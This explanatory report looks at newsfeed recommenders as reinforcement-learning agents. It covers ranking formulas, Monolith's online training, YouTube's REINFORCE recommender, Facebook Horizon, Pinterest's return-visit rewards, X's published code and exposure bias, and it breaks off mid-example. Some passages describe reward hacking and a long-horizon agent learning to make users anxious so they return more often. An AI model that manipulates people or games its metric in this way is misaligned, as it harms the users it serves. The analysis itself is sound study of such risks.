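# Newsfeed recommendation as a reinforcement-learning agent that retrains itself on society

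## What does it mean to treat a newsfeed as a learning agent?

A newsfeed is a scrolling list of posts, videos or articles that a platform such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X assembles separately for each user. Software called a recommender system, or recommender, selects and orders the items. It relies mostly on what the user has clicked, watched, skipped or shared, and on what similar users did with similar items. Engineers then use the user's reactions to today's feed to help train later versions of the recommender.

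Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning concerned with programs, called agents, that learn by acting on their surroundings. After each action, the agent receives a number that measures how the action turned out, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more of that number over time. Treating a newsfeed as a learning agent means treating the recommender as the agent, users as most of its surroundings, and clicks, watch time or return visits as the source of the number. Some parts of a real feed fit this description closely. Others fit only if the agent includes the company's engineers, which is more reasonable than it sounds.

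### How a ranked feed comes together

Platforms keep many details private, but the general design is known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced it together from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found that the same stages recur. Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough model (or, on some platforms, the list of accounts the user follows) cuts what remains, potentially millions of items, to around 500 candidates. A slower, more accurate model scores those. A last step adjusts the order so that, for example, one political argument doesn't fill the whole screen, and the user sees the top of the list.

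*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), Facebook's own account, uses the example of an imaginary user called Juan. Since Juan last logged in, one friend has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel, another has posted a video from a morning run, and a favourite page has published an article about viewing the Milky Way. These are three of more than a thousand posts that could appear in his feed. While the app opens, a lightweight model narrows the pool to about 500, and larger neural networks then estimate, for each post separately, how likely Juan is to like it, comment on it or share it.

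These reactions are what the industry means by engagement: Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, define it as the actions users take on recommended items, and include watch time and "dwell time" (how long someone lingers) along with clicks and comments. The platform has to turn several predicted reactions into one score, and it usually does so with a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\Pr(\text{like}) + w_{\text{comment}}\Pr(\text{comment}) + w_{\text{share}}\Pr(\text{share}) + \dots$$

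The probabilities come from models trained on past reactions. The weights set how much each kind of reaction counts, and changing them can reverse a ranking even when the probabilities stay the same. Suppose Juan has a 10% chance of liking the running video and a 1% chance of commenting on it, against 4% and 3% for the Milky Way article. If a comment counts the same as a like, the video ranks higher, by 0.11 to 0.07. If a comment counts five times as much, the article ranks higher, by 0.19 to 0.15. Real formulas have more terms, including penalties for items that look like spam or low-quality news.

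This design was still in use in January 2026, when X published the code for its "For You" feed, as the trade site PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X described a system that gathers posts from followed accounts and the wider platform, uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) to predict engagement probabilities for each post, and combines those probabilities into a weighted final score.

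The platform then logs what it showed, in what position, and what the user did, a step users never see. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves interaction records on over half a million videos. Even the simplest log mixes the user's preferences with the system's earlier choices. If Juan engaged with the first, third and sixth posts out of ten, that partly reflects his taste and partly people's tendency to pay more attention to posts near the top, where the recommender put them.

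### Three assumptions about what an action does

Engineers can treat choosing the next item as any of three kinds of learning problem, which differ most importantly in their assumptions about the future.

Supervised learning is the simplest approach. A model sees many past cases with known answers (this user, this video, watched for 48 seconds) and learns to predict the answer in new cases. It is judged on accuracy. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) notes that this can be described as RL with a horizon of a single step, where the reward is being right. The standard setup takes the data as given, so the objective of a click predictor trained on last month's log has no term for how showing a video today may change what the user clicks tomorrow.

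Someone has to add a rule, such as "sort by score and display the top ten", to turn a model's predictions into actions. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes many deployed systems as occasionally updated predictive models with hand-designed rules on top. The University of California, Berkeley whitepaper calls for public documentation of what such systems optimise.

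In a contextual bandit, the system acts as well as observes. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several machines learns the payout only of the one played. At each step the program receives a context (this user, this evening), picks an action and receives a reward. Because it learns nothing about the items it didn't show, it has to use some of its choices to explore items of uncertain appeal and the rest to exploit what already works. The bandit model leaves out any effect of the action on the next context. After showing Juan twenty alarming clips in a row, a bandit algorithm still treats his twenty-first visit as a fresh draw from the same source as the first. Gilbert and colleagues see some safety in this, since an algorithm with no model of how its actions change people cannot plan to change them, though the people may still change.

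In full reinforcement learning, an agent's actions can affect what comes next. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

### One session, term by term

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the vocabulary with a hypothetical video app. A video starts when the user opens the app. The user can swipe to skip it, and if they watch to the end, the next one plays automatically. The formal terms apply to the app as follows.

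| Term | Symbol | In the video app |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s_t$ | The situation before step $t$: videos this user has watched and skipped, and for how long |
| Action | $a_t$ | The video to play next |
| Reward | $r_t$ | Seconds of that video watched |
| Transition | $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | The chance of each possible next situation, given the video played |
| Policy | $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ | The rule that takes the viewing history and gives the next video |
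| Discount factor | $\gamma$, from 0 to 1 | The worth of a second watched one step later, relative to a second watched now |

An engineer could write the policy by hand, such as playing recent videos on whichever topic the user most often watches to the end. That policy would bore people and never show them a topic that was new to them. With RL, the engineer specifies only the reward and the general form of the policy, and the algorithm adjusts the policy by trying videos and recording how long people watch.

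The quantity that the agent learns to increase is the return, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the session at step $T$, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, only the first term remains, so the agent is myopic, seeking the largest immediate reward and ignoring everything after. For other values, $1-\gamma$ can be treated as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, as in Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ therefore in effect plans about 20 steps ahead, which is under seven minutes if each video lasts 20 seconds.

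The discount factor $\gamma$ can change which clip the agent plays. Suppose a shocking clip holds a user for 60 seconds, after which they close the app, while a milder clip holds them for 40 seconds and leads to two more clips of 40 seconds each. A myopic agent compares 60 with 40 and plays the shocking clip. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the milder clip's return is $40 + 36 + 32.4 = 108.4$, so the agent plays that one instead. The break-even point is a discount factor of about 0.37. But a high discount factor doesn't always favor mild clips. If the shocking clip left the user anxious and checking the app every ten minutes, a patient agent would learn to play that one.

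Two rows of the table are less simple than they look. One is the reward. Seconds watched are a proxy for what the company cares about. Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that platforms settle for this proxy because they can't use revenue or user satisfaction to decide which post to show one person at one moment, but they can measure engagement for every post.

The other is the state, which the survey *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021) defines as the user's preferences together with their past history on the system. A platform can store the history but has to infer the preferences from it, so the state is only partially observed. Practical designs also shorten the history. In *RecoMind* (2025), an RL framework for large recommendation services, each session starts from a numerical summary of the user plus a fixed number of recently recommended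 items and the user's reactions to them, because a longer record makes the set of possible states grow exponentially. The framework's stated aim is long-term engagement at the level of the session, so "long-term" here means until the user exits, and the reward does not include how they feel the next morning.

Even the choice of agent is up to the modeller. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the whitepaper, considers two versions in his Interconnects newsletter post *Recommendations are a game*. In one, the application is the agent and the human is part of the state. In the other, the human is the agent, the computer and the world are the environment, and the reward is very hard to write down. Lambert finds the second more compelling. Only the first describes something a company could train, and this report uses that version.

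### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues separate three loops that people tend to lump together when they say a feed "learns".

Control feedback is the policy's immediate reaction to what it observes, while the policy itself stays the same. A thermostat, for example, turns the furnace on and off all day under one unchanging rule. In a feed, a user swipes past three cooking clips and the fourth is about football. The model's parameters haven't changed, but its output has, because the viewing history it takes as input now includes those swipes.

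Users' responses to earlier recommendations become training data, which changes the parameters of the next version of the policy. If thousands of users swipe past cooking clips this week, a newcomer who has never seen one may get fewer of them next week. This loop makes the system a learner, and Gilbert and colleagues think it also makes responsibility harder to assign. They ask who is answerable when someone starts watching violent extremist videos on YouTube and the system then learns to offer that person more.

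These two loops can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In a later Interconnects post, *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021), Lambert describes clicking on a YouTube topic after months or years away from it and finding the next day's feed full of it. Lambert suspects either that the model weights recent history heavily (control feedback) or that its parameters change quickly (behavioural feedback). The user sees the same screen in both cases, so watching one account will not establish whether a feed trains on its own results.

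The remaining loop, called exogenous feedback or exo-feedback, runs through the world outside the system's formal description. YouTube's recommendations may lead creators to make attention-grabbing videos, including ones that use outrage or conspiracy, because those get recommended. Gilbert and colleagues also give a milder example, in which a celebrity's face in a thumbnail may at first be an excellent predictor of clicks. Once a recommender acts on that pattern, makers of poor videos start putting celebrities in their thumbnails, viewers catch on, and the faces predict clicks less well.

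What counts as exo-feedback depends on what the designer left out of the agent's problem. A contextual bandit treats a user's growing boredom as an outside event because it cannot connect this to its last ten recommendations. An RL agent with a long enough horizon and rich enough observations could in principle model that boredom, and even the behaviour of creators, as part of its own problem. That would make it better at anticipating such changes, but would also let it influence them in pursuit of whatever it is optimising.

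Neither behavioural feedback nor exo-feedback requires RL. A click predictor that engineers retrain on fresh logs has both.

### "Human-driven RL"

That last point makes the framing useful for feeds that run no RL algorithm. Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2022 that one can view the way companies deploy ordinary machine learning as "human-driven RL". They did not claim that platforms had handed their feeds to end-to-end RL, and they listed reasons why doing so was difficult: millions of possible videos to choose among, human behaviour that depends on things no app can measure, and models so large that companies could retrain them daily at most.

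A platform has one version of its feed running, and an engineer proposes another, perhaps with a retrained model or a bigger weight on comments. In an A/B test, the platform gives the new version to a random group of users for a set period and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. If the chosen metric goes up, all users get the new version, and their reactions to it become the data for the next one. If not, the engineer drops it and tries something else. This process has the trial, reward and update of reinforcement learning, but the action here is a whole version of the feed instead of a single video. As Lambert put it in the earlier Interconnects post, the companies "are already playing this game", with a team of engineers deciding the updates where an RL agent otherwise would. According to the later post, the delay between collecting data and deploying a retrained model ranges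 from hours to weeks.

There is decent evidence that people do run this loop. Thorburn and colleagues report that platforms regularly adjust the weights in their scoring formulas as priorities or screen layouts change. For instance, a like means less if the like button is made bigger. After Twitter released its ranking weights, the file had already changed once by the time *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* came out from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Some companies automate part of the job. According to Thorburn and colleagues, Google and LinkedIn use algorithms to choose weights that raise one overriding metric, such as retention, which puts them somewhere between the human loop and a mechanical one.

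The company's rewards shape what the human loop selects for. Moehring and colleagues, whose group includes academics and former industry staff, write that companies reward product teams for showing short-term gains in usage. They want platforms to exempt some users from design changes for 12 months or more, so that slower effects have time to appear. Sloppy testing can shorten the horizon further. Lambert repeats a second-hand story that Facebook engineers used to stop A/B tests early when the winner looked obvious, which would favour whatever the engineers already believed.

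The outer loop can also have a longer horizon than the software inside it. A team might try ten myopic rankers, each of which predicts only the next click, and keep the one whose users came back most often over the following month. No part of that ranker computes anything about next month, but the team has still selected it for a delayed effect, possibly without knowing how the effect comes about. Checking that each model is myopic therefore doesn't show that the whole system is.

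The comparison does break down in places. Unlike an RL agent, the people who run a newsfeed can decide that its reward was a mistake. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to watch time after a flood of clickbait thumbnails. Gilbert and colleagues accept that having designers decide how predictions turn into actions can reduce reward hacking, where a system scores well on its metric while defeating the metric's purpose. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan is more sceptical and thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms. These views are compatible, because a team can have complete control over which version ships and still have a poor idea of how it will affect users.

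Gilbert and colleagues call RL a metaphor in this setting, and it seems right to treat it as one. "Human-driven RL" describes well how the results of a feed's past choices push its future choices toward a metric. The term gives no reason to think that the software plans ahead or represents its users' minds. Claiming that about a particular feed requires evidence about the algorithm it runs.

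## Do real newsfeeds learn online, and how much of it is reinforcement learning?

Some newsfeeds learn online, and the best-documented systems can learn from a user's reaction within minutes. Far fewer are known to plan ahead. A company can build a feed that does either without the other, but people often confuse the two because each makes a feed sound more like an RL agent.

Update frequency is how often new reactions change the model's parameters. Engineers can train a model once on a fixed log, or they can train it online, updating it while it serves people. The planning horizon is how far ahead the system counts reward when it chooses an action. A click predictor that retrains every minute is still myopic, because retraining only improves its predictions of the next click. An RL policy can count reward over several days even if it stops learning at launch.

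*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a Meta system of the latter sort, which bids in ad auctions on behalf of advertisers. Meta's engineers trained it entirely offline, on logs of about 200,000 week-long ad campaigns. They used a discount factor of 0.9998 per one-minute step, which gives an effective horizon of 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. They deployed the result as a couple of dozen fixed numbers inside a bidding formula that Meta already used. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, built something close to the opposite.

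### Monolith: minutes to update, one step to look ahead

In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe ByteDance's system for online training. They built it because people's interests change much faster than, say, the grammar of a language. Someone absorbed in one topic may drop it a minute later, but a model trained on last week's log will keep recommending it.

The system turns a reaction into a changed recommendation in these steps:

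1. When the app requests recommendations, the server writes the features behind that request to a queue, tagged with a unique key.
2. When the user clicks or likes something, the app writes the action to a separate queue.
3. A program called a joiner uses the key to match actions with features. Actions can arrive out of order or very late (a shopper may take days to buy something), so features wait in memory for a while and then on disk.
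4. Non-clicks vastly outnumber clicks, so the system keeps only a sample of them. This makes clicks look too common in the training data, and a correction at serving time brings the predicted probabilities back down.
5. A training machine reads the joined examples as they arrive and updates its own copy of the model.
6. The training copy sends its changes to the copy that serves users.

The last step is the hard one, because the models run to several terabytes and must keep serving while new parameters arrive. Liu and colleagues therefore treat two groups of parameters differently. The sparse parameters, which make up most of the model, form a table with a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each user, each video and so on. Only a few of the rows change in any short period. The dense parameters are the weights of the neural network that combines the rows. All users share these weights,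 and they change slowly.

Monolith therefore keeps a list of the rows touched since the last transfer and sends only those, at intervals of minutes. It sends the dense weights once a day, when traffic is lowest. If 100,000 rows change in a minute and each holds 1,024 numbers, the transfer is about 400 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the whole model's size.

A user's row in the table is a learned parameter, but it works much like a running memory of that person. The row can change within minutes of a binge on cooking clips, while the network that uses it is updated only at night. This blurs the line between control feedback (same rule, new input) and behavioural feedback (new rule).

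Liu and colleagues tested how much the speed helps in two ways. The public test used a week of ad-click records released by the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on five days of data, then fed it the remaining two days in slices, testing it on each slice before training on it. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC is given below on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

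| Time between updates | AUC with online training | AUC with batch training only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Each increase in update frequency helped, but by less than the one before. Updating every five hours gained 0.24 points over not updating at all. Going from five hours to one hour added 0.12, and going from one hour to half an hour added 0.02. The data came from a fixed log, so the model's choices did not affect which ads people saw next. The test therefore measures the value of fresh data but not the feedback loop that online training creates in a live product.

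The other test was live, on one of ByteDance's production advertising models. Online training beat batch training on each of seven days, improving AUC by 14.0% to 18.1%. These gains are surprisingly large, since the best relative gain in the public test was under half a percent. The paper gives neither the starting AUC nor the age of the batch-trained model, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from comparing against a weak model, such as an outdated one.

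ByteDance's engineers also found that backing up the data only once a day did almost no harm, although they had expected minute-level updates to require more frequent backups. They calculated that a service with 15 million daily users and 1,000 parameter servers would lose one day's feedback from 15,000 of those users every ten days.

The production recommendation model in the Monolith paper has separate parts that each predict one kind of user behaviour, and the paper measures success by the accuracy of those predictions. Monolith updates about as fast as any published system, but its horizon is a single step, so it doesn't optimise for anything that happens later.

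The product the paper names is BytePlus Recommend, which offers ByteDance's recommendation technology to other businesses, though it also mentions short-video ranking as a motivation. Many readers take the paper as a description of TikTok's feed. TikTok may well run something similar, but the paper doesn't establish that it does, let alone that it did in 2026.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

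In the classic case of real RL in a feed, Chen and colleagues at Google reported in 2019 that they had put a policy trained with REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, into YouTube's live recommendation system. Rawat covers that work in detail.

The policy was one of several systems that each nominated videos. A separate model then ranked the pooled nominations and built the page users saw. The policy's state was a numerical summary of the user's watch history, and its action was one video from a catalogue of millions.

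REINFORCE adjusts the policy's parameters, written $\theta$, in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onward, as before. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the chosen video more likely in that situation. If a lot of watching followed the choice, the update pushes hard in that direction, and if little followed, it pushes weakly. Over many examples, probability moves toward videos that precede a high return.

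The formula assumes that the policy being trained also chose the videos in the log, but at YouTube, older and parallel recommenders had chosen them. The new policy had to learn from those choices because testing a policy means showing real videos to real people. Rawat describes a small simulation of this problem from the paper. There are ten items, and item $i$ gives a reward of $i$, so item 10 is best. The old recommender shows each item in proportion to $11-i$, so item 1 appears ten times as often as item 10. A learner that ignores this ends up choosing items in proportion to reward times past exposure, or $i(11-i)$. It gives items 5 and 6 about 14% of the probability each, and the best item under 5%.

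The remedy is to multiply each logged example by an importance weight,

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is the policy that made the choice. If the old recommender showed a video 0.1% of the time and the new one would show it 1% of the time, the example counts ten times. If the old one showed it 10% of the time and the new one would show it 2% of the time, the example counts a fifth. In the simulation, the weighted learner finds item 10.

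Google's engineers had to compromise to use this at scale. They trained a second model to estimate $\beta$, because some of the older recommenders were deterministic or outside the team's control. They capped the weights at $e^3$, about 20, to stop a few rare examples from dominating. The weights also correct only for the choice of video in a given situation, not for how often the new policy would bring users into that situation. They can't correct for videos that the old system never showed, either.

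They made one more change because YouTube shows many videos at once. If the system draws $K$ videos from the policy, a given video appears at least once with probability $1-(1-\pi_\theta)^K$. Optimising that probability multiplies each update by $K(1-\pi_\theta)^{K-1}$. YouTube used $K=16$. For a video with a 0.1% chance per draw, the multiplier is nearly 16, and for one with a 30% chance, it falls below 0.1. The learner therefore stops adding probability to a video that will almost certainly appear anyway, and adds it to the next most likely videos instead.

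In live tests, the importance weights raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53% without significantly changing watch time. They also nearly tripled nominations from outside the historically most-shown videos. The adjustment for showing many videos then raised watch time by 0.85% over the previous version but lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. Loosening the cap on the weights from $e^3$ to $e^5$ reduced watch time by 0.52%, a large share of the 0.85% gain.

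YouTube's policy trained continuously on data less than 24 hours old and counted reward over 4 to 10 hours, so it both learned online and looked ahead. But it is unclear whether looking ahead helped. Rawat points out that Chen and colleagues never tested the system without future rewards, and that their simulations have no changing user state. The measured gains came from correcting a bias in the logs and from handling a page of many videos, and a recommender that ignores future rewards could use both fixes.

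### Notifications, new products and return visits

Facebook's RL platform from the same year is called Horizon. Its best-documented use was notifications, where a policy decided whether to send or drop each possible notification. According to Rawat, Facebook used RL because a notification's value can arrive long after the decision to send it, and the supervised predictor it was replacing could not capture that.

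Before training, Horizon fits a model to the logs to test whether the problem is sequential, a check that more of the literature could use. If nothing in the current state helps predict the next one, a supervised score will work as well as reinforcement learning. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts reward, a bandit is enough.

Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. The first policy was trained on logs from the old system. It estimated the long-run value of sending and of dropping each notification, and sent it with a probability that depended on the difference. The reward included a penalty for each notification sent, and a controller held the sending rate close to the old system's, so the policy could not improve its results simply by sending more. Facebook then retrained the policy daily on the data it generated. In A/B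 tests, it initially performed about as well as the old system and improved as more of the training data came from its own decisions. Facebook reported more activity and more of what it calls meaningful interactions.

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, used RL for products so new that they had little history. The state described a product rather than a person, and each step was a day. The discount factor was 0.5, so a sale three days after the first step counted for an eighth as much. The ranking combined the RL score, whose share was capped, with an ordinary click prediction. In a week-long test in 2021, page views of new products rose by 8.67% and their sales value by 18.03%. "Long-term" in a recommendation paper can therefore refer to a product's early life rather than to effects on the shopper.

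In 2023, engineers at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou (Cai and colleagues) described an RL system trained directly to shorten the time between a user's visits, and reported that they had deployed it in the app. This goal has a longer horizon than YouTube's and is harder to learn. A user who comes back on Thursday saw perhaps two hundred videos on Wednesday, and the log doesn't show which of them, if any, prompted the return.

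### What companies were building by 2026

At Pinterest, where users browse and save images, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour within a session that predicts return visits. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, they argue that return visits themselves are too rare, too delayed and too hard to trace to particular recommendations to serve as a training signal.

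Pinterest's engineers took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and tried to predict which would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% were. A model given hundreds of features of a single day's behaviour identified these users moderately well, with an AUC of 65 to 70 on the scale used above. The useful features were signs of depth, such as saving pins or following one pin to related pins, which the engineers call a "rabbit hole". Lightly touching many categories looked like a good sign at first, but it became a bad sign once the team compared each user's rate of activity with that user's own recent habits.

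Other analyses gave similar results. Users who had just saved and enlarged a pin on the home feed went on to see 7.8 more screens on average, compared with 4.5 for users who had only arrived there. Users returned about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions longer than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. Someone planning a wedding, for example, will save more pins and come back sooner whatever the recommender does.

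From this they built a reward for showing a pin, which adds up what the user does in the rest of the session:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_{t+i}$$

Here $r_{t+i}$ is the value of the action $i$ steps later, with points for saves, downloads and screenshots. If each of these is worth one point and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a save at the next step and a download two steps after that give $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$. Separate penalties apply to signs of disappointment, such as enlarging a pin and leaving it within a second. According to the paper, the method improved engagement and retention in live A/B tests, and Pinterest has deployed it in its home feed, related pins, search and notifications.

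The method needs no RL algorithm. An ordinary supervised model can learn to predict $R$ the same way it learns to predict a click. But $R$ is a discounted return, the quantity an RL agent tries to increase, so a model that predicts it is estimating how valuable each pin is if the feed carries on as it did when Pinterest collected the log. Ranking pins by that estimate changes the feed, and retraining on the new log gives new estimates. RL textbooks call this cycle policy iteration. Asking whether a company "uses reinforcement learning" would miss it, because the future rewards are in the training labels rather than the algorithm.

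A recommender can also be trained with RL without optimising long-term reward. Generative recommenders produce the identifiers of recommended items directly, much as a language model produces words, and some companies tune them with RL. Kuaishou's OneRec is the best-known example. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the RL in OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, trains the generator to agree with a reward model, the ranker, rather than to optimise long-term reward. Matveev and colleagues are promoting an alternative, so they have some interest in drawing the contrast sharply, but the logic is sound. If the ranker predicts only immediate reactions, RL that uses its predictions as the reward will optimise only for those reactions.

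The music recommender from the research group AI VK in Moscow is trained to account for future rewards. Its reward is one point for a like plus up to a tenth of a point for how much of the track the user played. The policy learns to increase the discounted total over a session, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The group extends YouTube's importance weight, which corrected for one choice at a time, to cover up to ten successive choices.

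The new policy had an estimated return per session of 0.631 on a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. A supervised model trained on tracks that people liked or finished scored 0.618, and the average in the log was 0.586. Without the importance weights, the RL policy fell to 0.613, below the supervised model. So in this experiment, correcting for old data mattered at least as much as using RL, which fits the YouTube results.

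Matveev and colleagues also tried something closer to everyday planning. A second model learns to predict how a listener will respond to a track. Before each recommendation, the system simulates several possible sequences of up to eight tracks, along with the listener's predicted responses, and plays the first track of the best sequence. With enough simulated sequences, even the supervised model matched the RL policy. But they used the same listener model to choose the sequences and to score them, and they say the result is not independent evidence of a better recommender.

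None of their results comes from live users, and offline estimates of this kind can be badly wrong. Rawat shows this with a simulated shop in which frequent discounts teach customers to wait for the next one. The task was to rank six discount policies from old logs. When the log came from a single policy that chose discounts at random, the usual estimation method produced a ranking with a correlation of −0.04 with the true one. The correlation rose to 0.70 when the log came from a mixture of seven past policies. The random policy had tried every action, but it kept customers' expectations in a narrow range. The best policy was never to discount, and three quarters of the time it dealt with customers of a kind that made up less than 1% of the random log. A feed's log likewise holds plenty of evidence about what today's users do when shown something unusual, but very little about people who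 have spent a month on a different feed.

### What X has published and changed

X is one of the few large platforms whose ranking code outsiders can read. The version X released in May 2026 still ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. These include following the author, as well as blocks, mutes and reports, which have negative weights. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, and a later step lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author.

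The formula has no term for future reward. The closest is the chance that the reader will follow the author. A follow would change which posts are available tomorrow, but the score counts only the follow itself. X's ranker is therefore myopic, like Monolith, and it also updates quickly, because the production model trains continuously on real-time data.

In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced two changes to its algorithm. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented them as a shift away from relying mainly on likes, replies and reposts. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) more cautiously described models meant to better predict how long users will view a post and which posts they will read to the end. It noted that X had not explained the rollout or how much weight these predictions would have relative to the existing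 ones.

The code that X released in May already included a prediction of how long a user would view a post. Better predictions of reading may well change what people see. Whether reading time is a better reward than likes is a question about objectives. The horizon doesn't change, because finishing a post is still a reaction to that post.

### One part of a larger machine

Set side by side, the systems show how little the two properties have to do with each other.

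| System | What the learner controls | How it takes in new data | How far ahead it counts reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith | Predictions of user actions | Within minutes for embeddings, daily for the rest | The present step |
| X's ranker | A score for each candidate post | Continuously | The present post |
| YouTube's REINFORCE policy | One of several lists of nominated videos | Continuously, from data under a day old | 4 to 10 hours |
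| Facebook's Horizon | Whether to send a notification | Daily | Later decisions about the same person |
| Taobao's RL score | Part of the ranking of new products | From daily product histories | Mostly the next few days |
| Meta's ad bidder | The settings of a bidding formula | Not at all after training | About three and a half days |

Rawat reviews deployments in recommendation, advertising, ride-hailing, inventory and several other fields, and concludes that companies use RL for a specific component and leave the rest of the system as it was. For example, the ride-hailing company DiDi uses RL to estimate the value of having a driver in a given place, but a conventional algorithm still matches drivers to passengers. Gains over the existing system are typically around one or two percent. Meta's ad bidder gained only 0.17% in one test and 0.16% in another, but this was well worth having at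 Meta's scale.

The caution has practical causes. An under-trained bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours. Experimenting freely with a feed annoys its users, and YouTube gave randomised recommendations only 5% of traffic when it tested them. The older system is also usually good after years of tuning, so RL has little room to improve on it.

A whole feed can have a longer planning horizon than its ranker. YouTube's RL policy optimized for outcomes hours ahead, but it could only nominate videos, and the ranker made the final selection. At Pinterest, the ranking itself now takes the rest of the session into account. The human loop around each of these systems can extend the horizon to weeks. How much this matters depends on whether a feed can gain by changing its users.

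### What outsiders cannot know

The code that X published in May reveals a lot about its system but omits the values of the weights in its formula, which determine what the system optimizes for. The code treats these weights as settings that staff can change while the system runs. The company was more open about them in 2023, when Twitter's release included weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute could see from those that a predicted "not interested" counted heavily against a post.

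X has also not published the full model that ranks posts. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann explains that earlier versions of the code contained visible rules, so readers could see whether particular accounts got special treatment. Now any preferences the system has are in the parameters of a neural network, which learned them from data that X has not published. X's May release includes a small working version of the ranker, but it has only two layers, and nobody outside the company can check how closely it behaves like the real one.

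Published code also becomes outdated. According to Social Media Today, X promised to keep its 2023 release up to date and never did. PPC Land reported that Musk committed to monthly updates with the January 2026 release, and the next major update came in May.

This problem is worse in the other companies' papers. Each describes one component at one time and was written by the people who built it. The YouTube paper is seven years old and the Monolith paper four, and the companies may since have expanded, scaled back or dropped either system. Companies also choose what to publish. They have more reason to report an RL system that worked than one that failed, and if a method gives them a large advantage, they have good reason to keep it secret. The public record could therefore overstate how well RL works in feeds and understate how widely companies use it.

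An outside observer can test how quickly a feed adapts, but not how far ahead it plans. Someone who opens a new account and watches ten videos about sailing can time how long the feed takes to fill with sailing videos. This puts an upper limit on how long the whole system takes to adapt, though it can't distinguish retraining from a fixed model reading a longer history. A myopic ranker and a planning one can show the same sailing video for different reasons. The myopic ranker may show it because people like this user tend to watch such videos to the end, while the planning ranker may show it because people who get into sailing come back every day for a month.

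## What happens when a feed is trained on data that its own choices produced?

A feed's log holds reactions only to items the recommender chose to show. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls this exposure bias and warns against reading a missing click as dislike. Users add another bias because they mostly watch and rate things they expect to enjoy.

Such data can make a bad model look good. In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues tested this on a partly synthetic set of film ratings, with every true rating known. They revealed only about 5% of the ratings, in the uneven pattern real viewers produce, and compared two deliberately flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for many one-star films, and the other did so for the same number of four-star films, which does far less harm.

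| Flawed predictor | True average error, in stars | Error on the revealed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one-star films for five-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Takes four-star films for five-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 |

The usual test gives a better score to the predictor that would recommend films people hate. People rarely watch and rate such films, so few of that predictor's mistakes appear in the log.

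Schnabel and colleagues fixed this with a method related to YouTube's importance weights, dividing each observed error by the probability of observing it. The weighted averages matched the true errors. The method requires those probabilities, which a platform can record for its own choices but has to estimate for its users' choices.

The bias also affects research that uses public data. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that a test on logged data favours recommenders similar to the one that produced the log. For instance, the film site MovieLens recommends films by matching users with similar histories, so new methods that do the same will probably score well on its popular datasets.

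All of this assumes that the user's reaction is fixed, whether or not the log contains it. The problem gets harder if showing an item changes the reaction.

### Different users, or the same users changed

Suppose a service has 100 users. Twenty enthusiasts click on political posts half the time, and eighty casual users click on them 5% of the time, for an overall click rate of 14%. The feed starts showing more politics, and the rate rises to 20%. That would happen if half the casual users got fed up and left, but also if everyone stayed and the casual users started clicking 12.5% of the time.

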